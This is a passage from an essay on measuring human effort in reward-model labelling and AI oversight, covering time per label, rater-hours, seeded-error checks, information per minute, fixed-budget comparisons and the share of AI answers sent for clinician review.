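The full protocol probably produced better labels, because its 2.1-point lead over the AI notes is too large to be explained by the choice of pairs. Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore account for the entire 0.4-point gain, and the 0.7-point gap between plain annotation and the AI notes is only slightly stronger evidence of a difference in label quality.

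We can't tell which method produced the largest gain per hour. If the three sets had equal numbers of labels, the protocol gained more per hour than plain annotation if each label took less than eight times as long (3.2 / 0.4 = 8). The slowest labels in the project took 30 times as long as the quickest, so the true ratio could be above or below eight. The protocol may not have been slow, because in the main project AI models checked many pairs in advance, which Liu and colleagues say made annotators much more efficient.

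The total effort is just as uncertain. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 78,000 to 117,000 labels. At 10 seconds each, the lower number would take about 220 hours. At 5 minutes each, the higher number would take 9,750 hours, which is 45 times as long. Knowing the average time per label would narrow the range to a factor of 1.5. The prices don't help much, because some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay.

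### Gain per label and gain per hour

An invented example shows how much the missing times can matter.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward-model score | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average time per label | 2 min | 6 min |
| Rater-hours | 33 | 100 |
| Gain per 1,000 labels | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gain per rater-hour | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Although B is better per label and A is better per hour, a developer with 100 hours of rater time still can't choose between them. Raters using A would produce 3,000 labels in that time, but nobody has measured how much a reward model would gain from those labels.

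Each extra label usually helps less than the one before. If A's gain grew with the square root of the number of labels, it would reach 2.0 × √3, or about 3.5 points, and A would be the better choice. If it levelled off at 2.5 points, B would be better. To match B, A's gain has to rise by half when the number of labels triples, and only an experiment can show whether it does. The gain could easily level off if the extra labels are poor. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data, the reward model hardly improved.

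Part of the comparison needs no extra human work. The developer can train a reward model on a random 333 of B's labels, which took about 33 hours to produce, and compare its gain with A's 2.0 points. This comparison would be enough for someone with a budget of 33 hours. For a budget of 100 hours, the developer has to collect another 2,000 labels with A.

Preparation time can also change the answer. If B needs a rubric that takes 20 hours to write, 1,000 labels take 120 hours in total and 333 take 53. A plot of gain against rater-hours should include the preparation hours from the start.

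### A short set of figures

Suppose interface A asks raters to mark faults in single answers. With invented numbers, a full report could fit in one small table.

| Figure | Interface A |
|---|---|
| Time per judgment | Median 1.6 minutes, mean 2.0; middle half from 1.0 to 2.5; pauses over 10 minutes excluded |
| Total rater-hours | 43: 33 on labels used, 4 on training, 3 on test items, 3 on discarded work |
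| Raters and pay | 12 housing advisers, $30 an hour |
| Seeded errors | Caught 30 of 50; wrongly flagged 5 of 50 sound answers |
| Agreement | Kappa of 0.45 on 100 answers that two people judged |
| Workload | Raw NASA-TLX of 50, with all six ratings |
| Change across the session | Catch rate of 68% in the first half, 52% in the second |
| Gain against rater-hours | +1.0 at 15 hours, +1.6 at 27, +2.0 at 43 |

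The spread shows whether a few hard items took most of the time. Readers also need the mean to work out total hours, and the exclusion rule to judge how much slow work the researchers left out.

The total should include work that never reached the reward model. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide between, but judging them still took time. Some researchers keep such totals. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that labelling 41 papers by hand for their audit cost about €6,300 in staff time. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI on auditing tasks, auditors spent just over 1,100 hours preparing tasks, answers and rubrics. The researchers didn't report agreement, because the auditors had developed much of their feedback together in discussions.

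Readers need to know who the raters were and what they earned, because an hour of a lawyer's time isn't interchangeable with an hour of a crowdworker's. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers often leave out raters' pay and language skills.

Seeded errors show whether an interface saves time but lowers accuracy. With only 50 faulty answers, the 60% catch rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the report should also give the number of test items. When raters compare answers, the equivalent figure is how often they choose a sound answer over a faulty one. If an AI helps the raters, the report should give separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

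Agreement shows whether another group of raters would be likely to give similar labels. Nagl notes that finer grading scales lower agreement, so a kappa from a ten-point scale isn't comparable with one from a yes-or-no question. Agreement with verified labels may also depend on how those labels were produced. Liu and colleagues had different combinations of people and AI relabel pairs that annotators had already verified. AI models that used similar human-labelled pairs as examples matched the verified labels on 93% of objective pairs, compared with 81% for people without AI tools. But the annotators who produced the verified labels had used AI tools, which could have favoured the AI models.

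Workload measures effort that timing does not, as it did in the Atlas study. The change across a session shows whether results from a short pilot are likely to hold for a full day's work, if the comparison uses the same raters at both points.

Small projects may not need every figure. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' completeness score counts only the details that apply to a task, so a project with a single rater isn't penalised for omitting agreement between raters. Times, total hours and some measure of error matter most, because without them a reader can't estimate how much effort it would take to repeat the work or how good the labels would be.

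Similar lists exist for people who oversee automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It recommends tracking how many errors operators detect, how often they agree and how quickly they react. It also recommends regularly inserting fake anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond. The checklist doesn't mention a false alarm rate by name.

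### Information per minute

Training a reward model for every design of a screen is expensive. A cheaper way to compare designs is to estimate how much information raters provide per minute. If a label is right with probability p, and either answer was equally likely to be the better one, it carries 1 − H(p) bits of information, where

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the label. A label that is always right leaves none, so it carries one bit. A coin toss leaves all of it and carries nothing. Dividing by the time t that a label takes gives

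information per minute = (1 − H(p)) / t

| Label accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

Small improvements in accuracy help a lot when labels are poor. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy quadruples the information per label, so it would be worth spending up to four times as long on each one.

Yang and colleagues had lawyers compare legal work in JudgmentBench. The comparisons were right 66.9% of the time and took a median of 1.92 minutes. Each one therefore provides about 0.084 bits of information, or 0.044 bits per minute. An hour of comparisons provides 2.6 bits, as much as two or three labels that are certain to be right.

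The formula can also help judge the screen in *DxHF*, which split answers into linked claims. The screen raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% but added 18 seconds per comparison. The information per label almost exactly doubles, from 0.039 to 0.078 bits. The new screen therefore provides more information per minute if a comparison on the old one took longer than about 18 seconds, which it probably did.

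These calculations treat mistakes as random and independent, but raters often make the same ones. JudgmentBench had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on a task. At 0.084 bits each, they would total 1.4 bits, but the answer to which level is better contains only one. Some of the information inevitably overlaps when several people answer the same question. If all 17 lawyers made the same mistakes, they would provide no more information than one lawyer, and the information per minute would fall to a seventeenth of the calculated value.

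Shared mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers, can do more damage when they occur across many different pairs. Under Yang and colleagues' simple model, the lawyers would have been right only 57% of the time if both outputs had been equally long. At that accuracy, a comparison provides 0.014 bits of information, a sixth of the original figure.

Accuracy depends on what counts as a right answer, which in JudgmentBench was the order the researchers intended. Information per minute is therefore most useful for comparing two screens on the same items, and a developer should still confirm the result by training a reward model on each screen's labels.

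### What a fixed budget buys

Three recent studies come closer to comparing results at equal cost, but none of them measures how long people take.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, fixed the number of comparisons. They simulated raters who had to rank 100 items of known quality, and tested different ways of choosing which pairs to compare. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments in which players with similar results meet in each round. It favours pairs with a high value of

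P(A beats B) × P(B beats A)

which is greatest when each item has a 50% chance of winning. A comparison whose result is almost certain would reveal little. On average, the method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while random pairs analysed with the Bradley-Terry formula needed more than 17,500 to give a better ranking.

The method selects close pairs, which people tend to judge more slowly. It would still save time unless its comparisons took about seven times as long as random ones. The simulated raters were also less consistent on close pairs, as people are, so the result already allows for some of the extra errors. But real raters might have to wait between rounds, because the software uses the results of each round to choose the next pairs.

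Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, fixed the budget in dollars. They trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters to give helpful answers or write summaries, using preferences from either people or an AI. They priced a human example at $1.30 and an AI-generated one at about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. An AI judge then compared the trained models' outputs with reference answers.

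On helpfulness, AI-generated data did at least as well as human data at budgets of up to $1,000, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. Human data did better for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summaries, human data did not match AI-generated data at any budget.

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B show why a single point on the curve can mislead. For the model after training on human data, the table gives the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference.

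| Spending on human data | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 41% |
| $300 | 230 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 28% |
| $7,800 | 6,000 | 42% |
| $15,600 | 12,000 | 53% |

A developer who stopped at $300 would conclude that human data does harm. Someone who measured only the last point would see a gain of 12 percentage points and would miss that the first $7,000 or so had produced no improvement.

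The $1.30 price is a weak point in the study. Banerjee and colleagues took it from an earlier project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, and applied it to every human dataset. Their conclusions held for prices between $1.00 and $1.60, but the real differences in effort between datasets could be much larger. An average example in HelpSteer3, their best human source for helpfulness, has 1,052 tokens, compared with 180 in another of their datasets, and would take nearly six times as long to read. If they had measured the time spent on each dataset, they could have priced each one separately.

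Liu and colleagues also offer a budgeting formula, which multiplies the number of human labels, AI labels and automatically filtered pairs by a price for each. In their example, a developer with $50,000 spends half on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each. The other half is meant to pay for 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 and several million filtered pairs at $0.01, but the AI labels alone would use all of it. The formula also prices a human label at $0.50 however the annotator produced it, so a developer can't use it to choose between plain annotation and the full protocol.

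### The share of cases that people must review

For AI agents, the cost of oversight depends on how many cases people have to review as well as how long each review takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure the number of reviews needed to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. The researchers accept answers above a confidence threshold and assume that a clinician reviews the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

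R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the accuracy of the reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues chose the threshold for each system on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to reach 76% reliability even at the lower end of its confidence interval.

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
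| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent for review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Overall reliability | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The third row follows from the formula and the published figures. The two systems are almost equally accurate on their own, but people would review a third more cases with GPT-5.4 (392 instead of 296 out of 1,000) because its confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are wrong.

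No clinician reviewed these cases for the study, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. That seems optimistic, since people who judged a browsing agent's answers using its original record were right 73% of the time. If clinicians did no better, Sonnet 5 would still qualify at this threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not. Measuring reviewers' accuracy with seeded errors could therefore change which systems a hospital is willing to use.

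The share of cases reviewed also isn't a measure of hours. The basic calculation counts every review equally, though a system's least confident cases are probably harder than average. The share can also jump if a system uses only a few confidence levels. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9% of its cases reviewed and MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9%, although they were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors, because Qwen's nearest available threshold sent far more cases for review than the target required. The researchers therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets, much as a plot of gain against rater-hours compares interfaces over a range of budgets.

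### Objections to reporting effort

Breaks, forgotten tabs and different cut-offs distort logged times, so a 10% difference between two laboratories' figures means little. But a rough figure is much better than none. In *TurkScanner*, using the median instead of the mean changed the estimated total by less than a factor of two, while the published Skywork figures leave the total uncertain by a factor of 45. Times are most reliable for comparing two interfaces within one study, because the same rules apply to both.

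A more serious worry is that companies competing on gain per rater-hour may rush their raters, because that is the easiest way to improve the figure. Rushing could lower accuracy, as it may have in JudgmentBench, where the faster half of the comparisons were right less often. Publishing error rates beside the hours would reveal some of this loss. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and rest periods after demanding decisions. Companies could also measure speed without setting targets for it or tying pay to it.

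They could also make the figure look better by leaving out work, such as rubric writing or labelling done by unpaid researchers. A breakdown of the total, like the one for interface A, would make such omissions easier to notice.

Logging is also a form of workplace monitoring. The proposed times require only a record of when an item opened and when the rater submitted a verdict, with long gaps removed, so there is no need to record screens or heart rates. Publishing group medians protects individuals unless the group is very small. Seeded errors are hidden tests, so raters should know that tests will occur, even if they don't know which items are tests. The EDPS, a privacy regulator, recommends such tests, provided they don't impair operators' performance or affect the people whose cases are being decided.

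The 100 test items for interface A also take time, adding 10% to the 33 hours of useful labelling. In a project of 1,000 hours, the same 100 items would add only 0.3%, so there is little reason to leave them out of a large project.

These figures are still worth reporting when cheap AI labels are available. Banerjee and colleagues' results support using AI labels when the budget is small, but Liu and colleagues got much better results by combining them with human labels. After eight rounds of labelling and correction, their reward model scored 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it. They used AI models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may need less guidance.

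How human and AI work is combined also matters. Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on mixtures of human and AI-generated data, and the mixtures generally did worse than the better source alone. Liu and colleagues instead guided their AI labellers with similar pairs that people had already judged. People verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset, or less than 2%. Because each human label can guide many AI labels, a rater's mistake can affect more than one pair, so the raters' error rate matters more.

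If a project uses no human labels, gain per rater-hour has no meaning, and the report should give the cost of the AI labels instead. People may still have to check the AI's judgments. Banerjee and colleagues tested their AI judge against two of the researchers, who each judged 50 comparisons per task. On summaries, the two researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so comparing the AI with them gave little information about its accuracy.
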